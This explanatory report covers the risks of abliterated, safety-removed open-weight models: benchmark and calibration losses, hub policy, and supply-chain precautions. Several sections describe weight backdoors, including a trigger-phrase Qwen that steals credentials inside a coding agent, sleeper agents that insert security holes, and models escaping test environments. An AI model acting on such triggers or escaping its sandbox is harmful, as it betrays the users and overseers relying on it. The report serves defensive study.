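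If Hugging Face considered a model's configuration as well as its marketing, uploaders would find it harder to get around its decisions by renaming the model. This would also take more work, because somebody would have to test the model or examine its training data. Andrew Arditi, whose research with colleagues provided the basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

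The most useful rule for downloaders' safety would probably cover disclosure rather than refusals. A hub could require anyone who uploads an altered model to name the exact version they started from and the method they used, and it could check the starting version with existing descent tests. This would not expose a backdoor, but it would make a mislabelled copy easier to spot, and the hub wouldn't have to decide which models people ought to have.

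### A new owner, and the July intrusion

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*, Yildirim (2026) quotes chief executive Jensen Huang's promise that the hub will stay open to "the entire AI ecosystem". Developers will not have to use Nvidia's hardware. Huang also says Nvidia can help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models.

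These promises cover access and competition, but not whether Hugging Face will keep hosting safety-removed models or change how it scans files. A much larger company may face more pressure to remove such models, and could also afford checks the hub doesn't currently make, such as reviewing every new chat template. Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia earlier in the year because it did not want one dominant investor. Yildirim notes that the sale could worry developers who valued that neutrality.

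A hub's own security matters too, because an intruder might alter a model without the producer's knowledge. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had checked its published software packages and found them clean. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises later findings of no unauthorised changes to the company's software and no writing to its databases from the machines that investigators examined.

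Dubach stresses that such findings are limited to what the investigators looked at. The findings are still reasonable evidence that the intrusion did not alter hosted models. Anyone who kept a copy of a model downloaded before July can check further by comparing its hash with that of the same version on the hub today.

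## Does removing refusals harm a model's other abilities or its calibration?

Removing refusals usually does little harm to a model's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. It more consistently lowers scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a few altered models have become much worse at mathematics or science. The effect on calibration is largely unknown, because none of the studies discussed here measured calibration error in a model with safety removed.

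### Small losses in 2024

Arditi and colleagues gave 13 chat models the same tests before and after abliteration. These included MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to medicine, GSM8K, which has school math word problems, and three tests of science and common sense. On these five tests, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU.

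All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. Each question in this benchmark has a popular wrong answer. For example, one asks whether juice fasts detoxify the body, and the correct answer is that no scientific evidence shows they do. Arditi and colleagues point out that categories such as conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so an edit aimed at refusals could plausibly affect these answers more than it affects arithmetic.

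In all five model families, larger models lost fewer points on TruthfulQA. Qwen 1.8B lost 4.6 points, for example, while Qwen 72B lost 1.4. A model with a lower score can still reject false claims. When the researchers asked the edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that the Earth is roughly spherical.

### A popular altered Qwen

Researchers carefully edited the 2024 models themselves. A 2026 test instead compared the official Qwen3.5-27B with huihui-ai's abliterated copy, which had about 216,000 downloads on Hugging Face at the time. The MMLU score fell from 84.44% in the official model to 83.78% in the copy. On TruthfulQA, the MC1 score, which measures how often the model prefers the single correct answer, fell from 40.27% to 34.52%. The MC2 score, which measures the total probability the model gives to the true answers, fell from 58.25% to 51.39%.

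TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so on MC1 the official model got 329 right and the altered one 282. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the test used another 817 questions of the same kind. For a share *p* of *n* questions it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.72 percentage points for the official model and 1.66 for the altered one.

If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.72² + 1.66²), or 2.39 points. The 5.75-point drop would then be about 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

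The runs were not really independent, because both models answered the same questions. The standard error therefore depends on how many questions they disagreed on. Independence would imply about 384 disagreements. Two versions of one model probably disagree much less often, and with 150 disagreements the same drop would be nearly 4 standard errors. The figure of 2.4 standard errors thus probably understates the evidence for a real loss.

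The MMLU result is less clear because the 0.66-point drop could be chance. With about 14,000 questions on the test, that drop is about 1.5 standard errors. The altered model lost 1.42 points on the humanities questions and gained 0.48 on a group of miscellaneous subjects.

Arditi and colleagues followed the settings of a public leaderboard that used MC2, so the MC2 drop of almost 7 points is the one to compare with their results. It is larger than the drop for any of their 13 models, even though Qwen3.5-27B is bigger than most of them. The cause could be huihui-ai's method, which the account itself calls "crude", or something about the newer model. Nobody has published a comparison with a more carefully abliterated version of the same Qwen, which would show which explanation is right.

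### A court's model and two military tests

In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested models similar to those that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses to translate and summarise documents. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.8% of requests about the most disturbing passages in the court's criminal rulings, but refused none after abliteration.

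After refusals were removed, the model's MMLU score fell by 0.7 points and its TruthfulQA score by 7.1, while its instruction-following score rose by 0.5. Its translation quality dropped by only 0.01 to 0.09 on a five-point scale. Three language models scored the translations and agreed only roughly, so the scores could miss small errors that a legal translator would notice.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses in one model. It compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with a public abliterated copy on seven general tests. The copy's average score was 12.3% lower in relative terms. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, the relative loss was 27.8%, which would take a model from 40% correct to about 29%. Because the test has so few questions, this figure is less precise than the average.

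The same researchers also abliterated their own model, EdgeRunner 20B, which they had adapted for military use from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It answered 3.0% of 221 realistic questions written by US Army veterans before the edit and 69.5% afterwards. Its general scores fell by 2.3% on average. Its GSM8K score did not change significantly, whereas the altered Gemma's had fallen by 18.2%.

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, reported changes in GSM8K scores ranging from a gain of 1.51 points, which could be due to chance, to a loss of 18.81 points, which is too large for chance to explain.

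### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers report results. A loss in percentage points looks smaller than the same loss as a share of the original score. The next table shows all results as relative changes.

| Altered model | Knowledge test | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues' 13 models, average | −0.8% (MMLU) | −1.6% | −6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.8% (MMLU) | Not tested | −14.3% (MC1), −11.8% (MC2) |
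| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.9% (MMLU) | Not tested | −9.9% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | −2.2% (MMLU-Pro) | No significant change | −13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −17.7% (MMLU-Pro) | −18.2% | −17.1% |

The studies agree fairly well on TruthfulQA once their results are in the same units. The main outlier is Gemma 3 12B, which also lost a great deal on knowledge and mathematics tests.

The choice of tests can't explain that outlier, even though MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU and might expose damage that the original misses. FitzGerald and colleagues gave EdgeRunner the same seven tests and found far smaller losses. The two models differ in their design, training and producer. The altered Gemma had also lost more of its refusals, answering 95.5% of the veterans' questions. Any of these differences could have contributed, and two models are too few to separate their effects.

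FitzGerald and colleagues also read some of the questions that the original EdgeRunner answered correctly but a heavily edited version got wrong. The edited model reasoned at the same length but made more mistakes, and the researchers found no major pattern in them. A user would therefore not be able to tell from the form of the worked answers that the model had become less reliable.

### Why a low KL divergence is weak reassurance

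Producers often report a modified model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original as evidence that they changed little besides its refusals. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, here the probabilities that each model gives to every possible next token. If the original gives token *i* the probability *P*(*i*) and the modified model gives it *Q*(*i*), the divergence is the sum of *P*(*i*) × log(*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*)) over all tokens. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

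Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%. If the altered model gives them 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.03, and if it gives them 60% and 40%, about 0.09.

Young calculated the divergence for the first token of the reply to 100 harmless prompts and described values below 0.1 as excellent preservation. The altered Gemma 3 12B scored 0.10, right at that limit, on its producer's sample prompts, but its scores on general tests fell 12.3%.

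Arditi and colleagues' results also show that an edit with a lower divergence can reduce a model's benchmark score more. They rejected any edit with a divergence of 0.1 or more. Qwen 7B's edit had a divergence of 0.069 and lowered its GSM8K score by 6.3 points, while Gemma 7B's had a divergence of 0.091 and lowered its score by only 0.7 points.

The first token of a reply is often a routine opening such as "Sure", which a damaged model can still produce. A mathematical solution contains many later tokens, and one error can ruin it. If an edit added a 1% chance of error at each step, a ten-step solution that would otherwise be correct would fail about 10% of the time.

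The sample prompts are mostly ordinary requests, so they may not use the abilities needed for a hard physics question. The reported divergence is an average, so a large change on a few prompts can be hidden by small changes on many others. A high divergence is a useful warning, but a low one can't replace a test of the ability the user cares about.

### What calibration error measures

A model can keep its accuracy and still become less useful if its confidence no longer matches how often it is right. Researchers can measure that confidence from the probability the model assigns to an answer or by asking it to state its confidence as a number, and the two measures may disagree.

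Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. To calculate it, a researcher groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them at 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

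*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on how the answers are grouped. If the model had got 28 of the 40 less confident answers right instead of 24, using two groups would give an error of 0.10. Putting all 100 answers in one group would give 0.02, because overconfidence in some answers would cancel underconfidence in others.

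A low calibration error is also not always a good sign. A model that got 72 of 100 questions right and gave 72% confidence every time would have an error of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which calibration error improved most in models so damaged that their accuracy and confidence were both near zero.

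### 21,600 stock forecasts

Fafuła came closest to testing what abliteration does to a model's confidence. The study compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with huihui-ai's abliterated copies, none of them quantized, after an audit of the files for accidental differences. Each of the four models played a research director at an investment fund, read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate in Polish, and forecast whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall.

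The study covered 60 shares over 18 weeks, and each model made every forecast five times, for 5,400 forecasts per model and 21,600 in total. Each forecast also had to include a confidence from 0 to 1 and one sentence arguing against the model's own decision.

Neither official model refused to make any forecasts, so there were no refusals for abliteration to remove. Weekly share prices are also nearly impossible to predict, so a consistent difference between two versions probably reflects a change in inclination rather than skill.

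| Measure | Gemma 4 26B after abliteration | Qwen3 30B after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that the share would rise | Up 12.2 points | Up 7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | Down 0.008 | Up 0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Words of concession, such as "although", per 100 | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
| Length of the self-criticism | Up 4.0 words | Up 7.4 words |

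The rising market can't explain the extra optimism, because the official and altered versions read the same material. In weeks when the market fell, the altered versions were also more optimistic than the official ones, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

The two models' stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's fell only slightly on average, but the share of its forecasts with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen became clearly more confident. Huihui-ai altered both models, so Fafuła attributes the difference to the base models. That is plausible, but huihui-ai may not have treated the two identically.

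A model's stated confidence also differed from its behavior. All four models gave consistent forecasts in 91% to 95% of cases when they repeated the task. The altered Gemma reported less confidence than the official version but was no more likely to change its forecast.

The changes don't look like general damage. All four models always formatted their answers correctly, and Qwen did equally well before and after abliteration on Fafuła's other instruction-following checks. The altered Gemma did worse on one of those checks, which asked it to name an event that would reverse its decision. The share of its answers with a concrete price or level fell from 95% to 85%.

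### Did the forecasts become less well calibrated?

Higher confidence means worse calibration only if accuracy didn't rise with it. Fafuła describes all four models as no better than a coin flip but doesn't report how often each was right, so readers can't calculate their calibration errors from the study.

Qwen's calibration probably got worse, based on a rough calculation. Almost all of its forecasts had confidence above 0.60. If the original and modified versions were each right half the time, the gap between average confidence and accuracy would have grown by 0.109.

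The extra optimism might have raised accuracy a little, because the market rose in most weeks. Suppose 60% of the forecasts were for shares that went up. Switching a typical forecast from "fall" to "rise" would then raise its chance of being right from 40% to 60%. With 7.4% more forecasts of a rise, Qwen's accuracy would increase by about 1.5 points, far less than the 10.9-point increase in its confidence.

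Under the same assumption, Gemma's calibration might even have improved, because its accuracy would rise by about 2.4 points while its confidence hardly changed. These figures are only illustrations. Fafuła published all 21,600 decisions, so other researchers should be able to compare them with actual share prices and calculate the real calibration error. They would also have to assume that the models' confidence numbers represent the probability of being right.

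### How far the stock study can be generalised

The increase in optimism is the study's best-supported result. Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data, and it appeared in both model families. A second prediction, that abliteration would remove many forecasts with confidence of 0.45 or less, failed because the official models made almost none. Fafuła chose the 0.60 cut-off after seeing the data, and at that level Gemma moved in the opposite direction from the prediction.

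Fafuła also finalized the list of doubt words after the run, although the plan had been to do so beforehand. A shorter list gave a result in the same direction, so the finding didn't depend on one particular list. It still needs to be repeated with a list chosen in advance.

All of this comes from one author's study of one task, in one language, with models altered by one producer. The models were also playing the role of a fund's research director, and their greater optimism about shares may not carry over to other roles, such as a doctor's assistant assessing symptoms. Fafuła acknowledges that the change could reflect a more general tendency to be positive or agreeable, and that finding out would require a test outside finance.

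The finding about wordiness has a little support from elsewhere. Wuhrmann and colleagues report that a technician at the Swiss court who informally tried the abliterated Llama also noticed that it had become wordier.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model can decline a request because it classifies the request as harmful or because it lacks the information to answer. Abliteration targets the first kind of refusal. If it also weakened the second, the model would make up more answers.

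Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, show why researchers should count refusals for lack of evidence separately from refusals of harmful requests. They asked three models that can read images questions that the images couldn't answer. Telling the models to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised refusals by 19.4 to 45.2 points. Telling them to refuse harmful requests had a smaller effect, ranging from −2.3 to +13.2 points. The two kinds of refusal seem partly separate, but the smaller increases in some models suggest that they can overlap.

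Suresh and colleagues also found that further training to make models refuse more could produce replies that both declined and attempted an answer. They did not test models with safety removed, so their results don't show how abliteration affects a model's tendency to respond "I don't know" when it lacks an answer.

The military study contains a limited measurement. One of its question sets had 1,047 machine-written questions, many of them unanswerable because they used invented terms or omitted essential details. For example, one question asked about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare systems without saying which carrier.

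| EdgeRunner 20B's reply | Before abliteration | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 4.3% | 76.0% |
| Refused on safety or policy grounds | 95.3% | 20.6% |
| Said it lacked the information | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In this case, abliteration removed refusals that had stopped the model from answering questions with no real answer, and some of the new replies were probably invented. The model rarely admitted ignorance even before abliteration, so there was little of that behavior to remove.

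The count may exaggerate the problem because the researchers' software examined a reply further only if it contained a phrase such as "I can't". A reply that pointed out the missing carrier in other words would have counted as an answer. The study also did not report how many answers were false.

TruthfulQA is related to hallucination, but it tests whether a model chooses popular falsehoods, not whether it invents court cases or medical references. A proper test would ask the official and altered versions both answerable and unanswerable questions, then count false answers and "I don't know" responses separately. None of these studies ran such a test on abliterated or fine-tuned models.

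### Abilities that improve

Training a model to refuse can also discourage useful answers. One language model classified 12.3% of the summaries by the court's original Llama as softening or leaving out sensitive details, compared with 3.7% of those by the abliterated version. Classifications of softening often varied between language models, and the two versions' summaries differed in length. Wuhrmann and colleagues read some of the summaries themselves and found that the original sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence that the altered version kept.

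*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that suppressing Gemma 3 27B's refusal direction improved its ability to detect concepts inserted into its internal activity. The researchers inserted a pattern for a concept such as "bread", then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The original model reported an injection in 10.8% of the trials that contained one, and never when there was none. After the researchers suppressed its refusal direction, it detected 63.8% of injections and named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

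The researchers suggest that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this stops them from reporting a change they can detect. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to affirm having thoughts, and detection also rose.

False alarms increased from zero to 7.3%. If half of all trials contained an injection, about one in ten of the altered model's reports of an injection would be wrong. The altered model also became incoherent when the researchers injected stronger patterns. Better performance on this unusual test therefore doesn't show that the model judges the correctness of its ordinary answers any better.

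### A defence that can make removal costlier

Developers may be able to train models so that removing their refusals does more damage to their other abilities. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three small models to give longer refusals that described the topic neutrally, declined the request and explained why. They hoped this would spread the refusal signal across more of the model, so that an edit couldn't remove it without affecting other abilities.

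After abliteration, all three protected models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the unprotected versions refused 14% to 21%. The effect on MMLU scores varied.

| Model | Loss without the defence | Loss with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47.5% to 46.8% | 46.4% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.9% to 59.6% | 59.6% to 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.6% to 64.0% | 65.0% to 64.5% |

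Abliteration lowered the scores of two of the models by about 5 points with the defence and about 1 point without it. Qwen2.5 3B lost slightly less with the defence than without it. The protected Qwen2.5 1.5B also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, rose from 26.7 to 49.5.

If developers adopt this kind of training, the damage from abliteration could depend heavily on the base model. A producer's good results with last year's Qwen would then be poor evidence about this year's.

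### Separating abliteration, fine-tuning and quantization

Fine-tuning away refusals can also lower TruthfulQA scores. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues that found this, and they describe the loss of general ability from such training as minimal. Because scores drop with both methods, the results suggest that removing refusals affects this test regardless of the method.

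Any fine-tuning can also weaken skills that the new examples don't cover. In the *SilentCall* study, this happened to the smaller clean model, which still had its refusals. To measure how much harm removing refusals by fine-tuning does, researchers would need to compare the altered model with one that had the same amount of training on similar examples that leave its refusals intact.

Quantization can damage calibration even in a model whose refusals have not been removed. *Bits or permutations* (2026) tested small official models on multiple-choice questions. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, quantization to 4 bits reduced accuracy from about 49% to 35%, while average confidence stayed at about 68%. Calibration error rose from 0.182 in the uncompressed model to 0.332 at 4 bits, but only to 0.183 at 8 bits.

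A model with 1.7 billion parameters degraded less, with its calibration error rising from 0.240 at 8 bits to 0.284 at 4 bits. Models with 27 billion parameters may degrade even less, though results from two small models can't establish that. The researchers used a simple form of rounding, whereas many GGUF files use more elaborate ones.

Other studies differ on the size of the effect. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found mostly minor changes in confidence, but a 13% drop for a 4-bit Llama-2 7B on one set of questions. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Proskurina and colleagues, who found that 4-bit compression increased calibration error and particularly affected questions on which the model was already uncertain. It also cites evidence that researchers can correct a compressed model's confidence afterwards,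 which suggests that the distortion follows a pattern.

Most people who run safety-removed models at home use copies that have also been quantized, meaning that their weights are stored at lower precision. A 16-gigabyte copy of a 27-billion-parameter model, for example, stores each weight in slightly under 5 bits on average. If a user finds that copy less accurate than the official model on a company's website, abliteration may have little to do with the difference.

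Separating the effects of abliteration and quantization requires testing a model's official and abliterated weights, each at full precision and quantized in the same way. Comparing the two full-precision versions shows the effect of abliteration, and comparing the two official versions shows the effect of quantization. The quantized abliterated version shows whether combining the changes does more damage than their separate effects would suggest. None of the studies here tested all four versions.

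## Which precautions reduce which risks?

No single precaution covers every risk of a safety-removed model. In the table, "Stops" means the precaution eliminates the risk, "Reduces" means it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a dash means it does not affect the risk.

| Risk | Safe format, no custom code | Official template | Origin check | Fixed version | Isolation | Limited tools | GGUF rebuild | Comparison with official model |
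|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code run on loading | Reduces | Reduces | — | Reduces | Reduces | — | — | — |
| Hidden template instructions | — | Stops | — | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Weight backdoor | — | — | — | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | — | — |
| False lineage | — | — | Reduces | Reduces | — | — | — | — |
| Lost quality | — | Reduces | — | Reduces | — | — | — | Reduces |

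Replacing the supplied template with the official one stops instructions hidden in the template and removes one way of running code. It can also restore lost quality if the altered copy came with an outdated template, as huihui-ai's Gemma did. The replacement takes little effort, but a fine-tuned model may need a template other than the official one.

An origin check compares hashes or tests whether a model descends from its stated base model. It can show that the stated base is wrong, but it won't catch every undisclosed edit, and it takes some technical skill.

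### Refusing custom code

To refuse custom repository code, a user leaves "trust_remote_code" off and chooses another model if a model won't load without it. An abliterated Qwen that needs code the official Qwen doesn't is suspicious. This precaution rules out some models with unusual designs, but few popular ones.

Storing weights in a safe format has even fewer drawbacks. In NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, cyber security agencies from eight countries advise using such formats where possible because they rarely have significant downsides. The table entry is "Reduces" because the 2026 flaws in Hugging Face's libraries let code run even with the option off, so users also have to keep their software up to date.

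### Fixing the version

A model hub keeps a history of each repository and gives every saved change an identifier. A program that requests a model by name alone normally gets the newest version, which may not be the one the user checked. A user can stay on the checked version by requesting its identifier and recording the hash of the downloaded file. This keeps out all later changes but does not protect against problems already in the file.

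A user who pinned the version of a Mir2k model on 24 November, for example, would never have received the malicious template but would already have had the trojan.

The recorded hash is also useful after an attack. KIberblick advises people to compare their files with the published hashes of the malicious models, which works even if someone has renamed the files. It also suggests that teams share one checked copy through an internal registry.

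The drawback is that corrections don't arrive automatically either, and each update needs a new check. An unchanged file can also start to behave differently. The trigger in *SilentCall*, for example, was a date in 2026.

### Isolating the model

An isolated environment is a separate computer, or a virtual machine that acts like one, with no saved passwords, access keys or private documents and no network connection. Malicious code that runs there can steal little and can't send it anywhere. Matsuoka points out that a model cut off from the network can't "phone home" by itself either, even if its weights contain a backdoor.

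Turning off the Wi-Fi on an everyday laptop is much weaker protection. Code that runs when the model loads could copy the user's passwords, install itself and wait for the connection to return. Isolation also fails if the user copies a harmful command from the model's reply and runs it on their ordinary computer.

Setting up a virtual machine takes time, and giving it full use of a graphics card can be difficult. A model without a network connection also can't search the web. The settings are easy to get wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had models escape from test environments that summer and hack real organisations. Most people who download a model don't have the specialist staff those companies have.

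### Limiting an agent's tools

An agent's model can only request an action, such as reading a file, and other software controls whether it happens. A prompt telling the model to protect passwords may influence its behaviour, but an operating-system restriction can block access to them even when the model requests it, according to Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026).

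Limits on what an agent can read matter as much as limits on what it can write. An agent that can write only to one project folder may still be able to read access keys elsewhere on the disk. Limits on an agent's tools don't protect against code that runs when the model is loaded, because that code never goes through the agent's software.

Tighter limits make an agent less useful. It fails at tasks that need more access or stops to ask permission.

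### Rebuilding a GGUF file

Rebuilding a GGUF file produces a new copy without the bytes that loading programs ignore. Düzgün says gguf-radar does this without changing the weights, and that it also cleans malicious templates. After a rebuild, a command like the one in Mir2k's models would have no trojan to extract.

The table has a dash for code run on loading because the loader would never have run those bytes anyway. A rebuild also leaves any backdoor in the weights. The eight agencies warn that attackers can hide pieces of malware in the weights, and these would also survive a rebuild.

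Rebuilding the file changes its hash, so users should compare the original file's hash with the publisher's before they rebuild. They also need enough disk space for a second copy, and they have to trust the tool. Gguf-radar had been public for only two days when KIberblick recommended running it in isolation.

### Comparing the copy with the official model

A user can test whether an altered copy is good enough by giving it and the official model the same questions from their own work. Both models should have the same quantization, template and settings, or the comparison will measure those differences as well. Some questions should have no answer, so the user can see whether the altered model makes things up more often than the official one.

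Even 100 questions can reveal a large loss of accuracy. Suppose only the official model answers 12 of them correctly, and only the altered model answers another 3 correctly. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time. For a split of 8 to 4, the figure would be about 39%, so the user couldn't tell a small loss from chance.

Comparing the modified model's output quality with the official model's takes several hours and a computer that can run both. The comparison also can't measure quality on requests that the official model refuses, which may be the ones the user cares about most. For those, the user can only test similar tasks that both models will do.

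The comparison will probably expose a hidden template instruction only if the instruction affects every answer, and it reveals almost nothing about a backdoor in the weights. Matsuoka adds that tests in a chat window can't certify how a model will behave as part of an agent.

### A hobbyist who chats offline

Suppose a hobbyist downloads a 16-gigabyte GGUF copy of an abliterated Qwen model from an unknown account and uses it only for chat. They update llama.cpp, use Qwen's official template, record the version and hash, and block the program's network access. Hugging Face's virus scan adds little protection here because, according to KIberblick, it covers only files under 2 gigabytes.

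The main remaining danger to the computer is an undiscovered bug in llama.cpp. The weights could still contain a backdoor, but it could only change the text on the screen. That text would do harm only if the hobbyist acted on it, such as by running a command or following false advice.

A bad answer does very little harm to someone writing fiction, but a false answer about the dose of a medicine could be dangerous, whether it came from a backdoor or from damage to the model's abilities. The hobbyist still doesn't know who edited the file or whether its description is complete. These precautions take an evening at most, and they leave fairly little risk for casual chat.

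### A company that gives the model a shell

Suppose a company gives a community fine-tune access to its source code and a shell, which lets the model run commands. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated the danger in October 2026. According to Caimito Agile Life, ProjectDiscovery's researchers altered a small Qwen model so that a trigger phrase made it request a command for stealing passwords and access keys, then ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

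The model made the harmful request for all 50 prompts with the trigger and the correct request for all 50 without it. In a full test, dummy credentials reached the researchers' server. The experiment's computing cost less than $50. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the researchers' warning that any model with edited weights, including fine-tunes and abliterated copies, can carry such a backdoor.

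The theft worked because the environment allowed both the command and the outgoing transfer. The test didn't show which of Codex's permission settings would have prevented it.

A careful company would refuse custom code, inspect the template, pin the version and run the agent in isolation. It would give the agent a copy of one project, no keys to live systems and access only to the network addresses the work requires. With these limits, the agent in ProjectDiscovery's test would have had no valuable keys to read and no route to the researchers' server. A monitor could also check each action, although the one that caught every hidden action in *SilentCall* had to recognise only one harmful command.

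The company should also keep its backups out of the agent's reach. Matsuoka warns that if an agent can alter them, restoring the system may fail or bring the problem back.

Even in an isolated environment, the agent has to write code to be useful. A backdoor could make it add a security hole, as one of the 2024 "sleeper agents" did, and the hole would reach users when the company released its software. Human review might catch it, but reviewing every line would use up much of the time the agent saves. Stolen code could also leave through any network address the company allows.

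The same file may be equally likely to contain a backdoor in both cases, but the company has much more to lose. The hobbyist reads the model's output before anything happens, while the company's agent acts before anyone has read its output. The agent may also read emails and bug reports from outsiders, so an attacker could send it the trigger, whereas the hobbyist's model receives only what the hobbyist types or pastes.

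### What official guidance covers

Australia's cyber security agency led the eight-country guidance, with partners including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency. The current version dates from March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists testing whether models behave as expected among the main additions.

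The agencies advise organisations to choose reputable providers where possible and to treat everything from the web as untrusted. They recommend a registry of approved versions, testing before use and periodically afterwards, and giving software only the permissions it needs. They link many of the risks to an attack classification from NIST, the US standards agency.

None of this guidance deals specifically with anonymous publishers. NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest examining suppliers' security practices and writing audit rights into contracts, but neither is possible with an account whose owner is unknown. The advice to use reputable providers, read strictly, would rule out most safety-removed models. The guidance also gives no way to compare a pseudonymous account that has published working files for years with one that opened last week.

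The agencies' suggestion to fine-tune or compress a model is also a poor fit for these models. They say that doing so can disrupt embedded malware and reduce some poisoning, but the "sleeper agents" kept their backdoors through further fine-tuning, and a user who downloads a compressed copy from a stranger has to trust one more account.

In October 2026, US agencies published voluntary guidance on isolating agents during tests. It is for developers of the most advanced models, not for people who download community ones. Still, Johnson reports a warning against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model, and that warning applies to the company with the shell.

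Microsoft and NVIDIA address the problem more directly in a joint paper from the same month, although neither company is an official body. In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Markovic (2026) summarises their advice to establish a model's provenance before testing its behaviour, and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. Most safety-removed models would probably get that entry. The entry makes the risk visible to whoever approves the model, but it doesn't help them decide whether to accept it.

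### Choosing an accountable publisher

A user can avoid many of these checks by choosing a model from a publisher they can identify and hold responsible. NVIDIA, for example, says it audits models' code and weights before signing and releasing them.

An official release also passes through fewer hands. Casper and colleagues argue that long chains of modification make it easier for one participant to add a backdoor and harder to work out who is responsible. GCSCC (2026), a report from an Oxford cyber security centre, finds similar problems with provenance and accountability in organisations that rely on outside models.

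An audit can miss a backdoor, and a known publisher may not pay for any damage. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, notes that companies running open-weight models themselves may lack the indemnification that many hosted services provide.

The user also has to accept the official model's refusals. A team writing ordinary software may rarely encounter one, so this is a small drawback compared with the risk of using a stranger's file. Security researchers encounter refusals more often, but an official open-weight model may still be enough, as it was for Hugging Face's staff after the July break-in.

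An organisation that needs a safety-removed model can have its own staff alter the official release, as EdgeRunner's developers did with their military model. It has to pay for the expertise and testing, but no unknown uploader has handled the weights.
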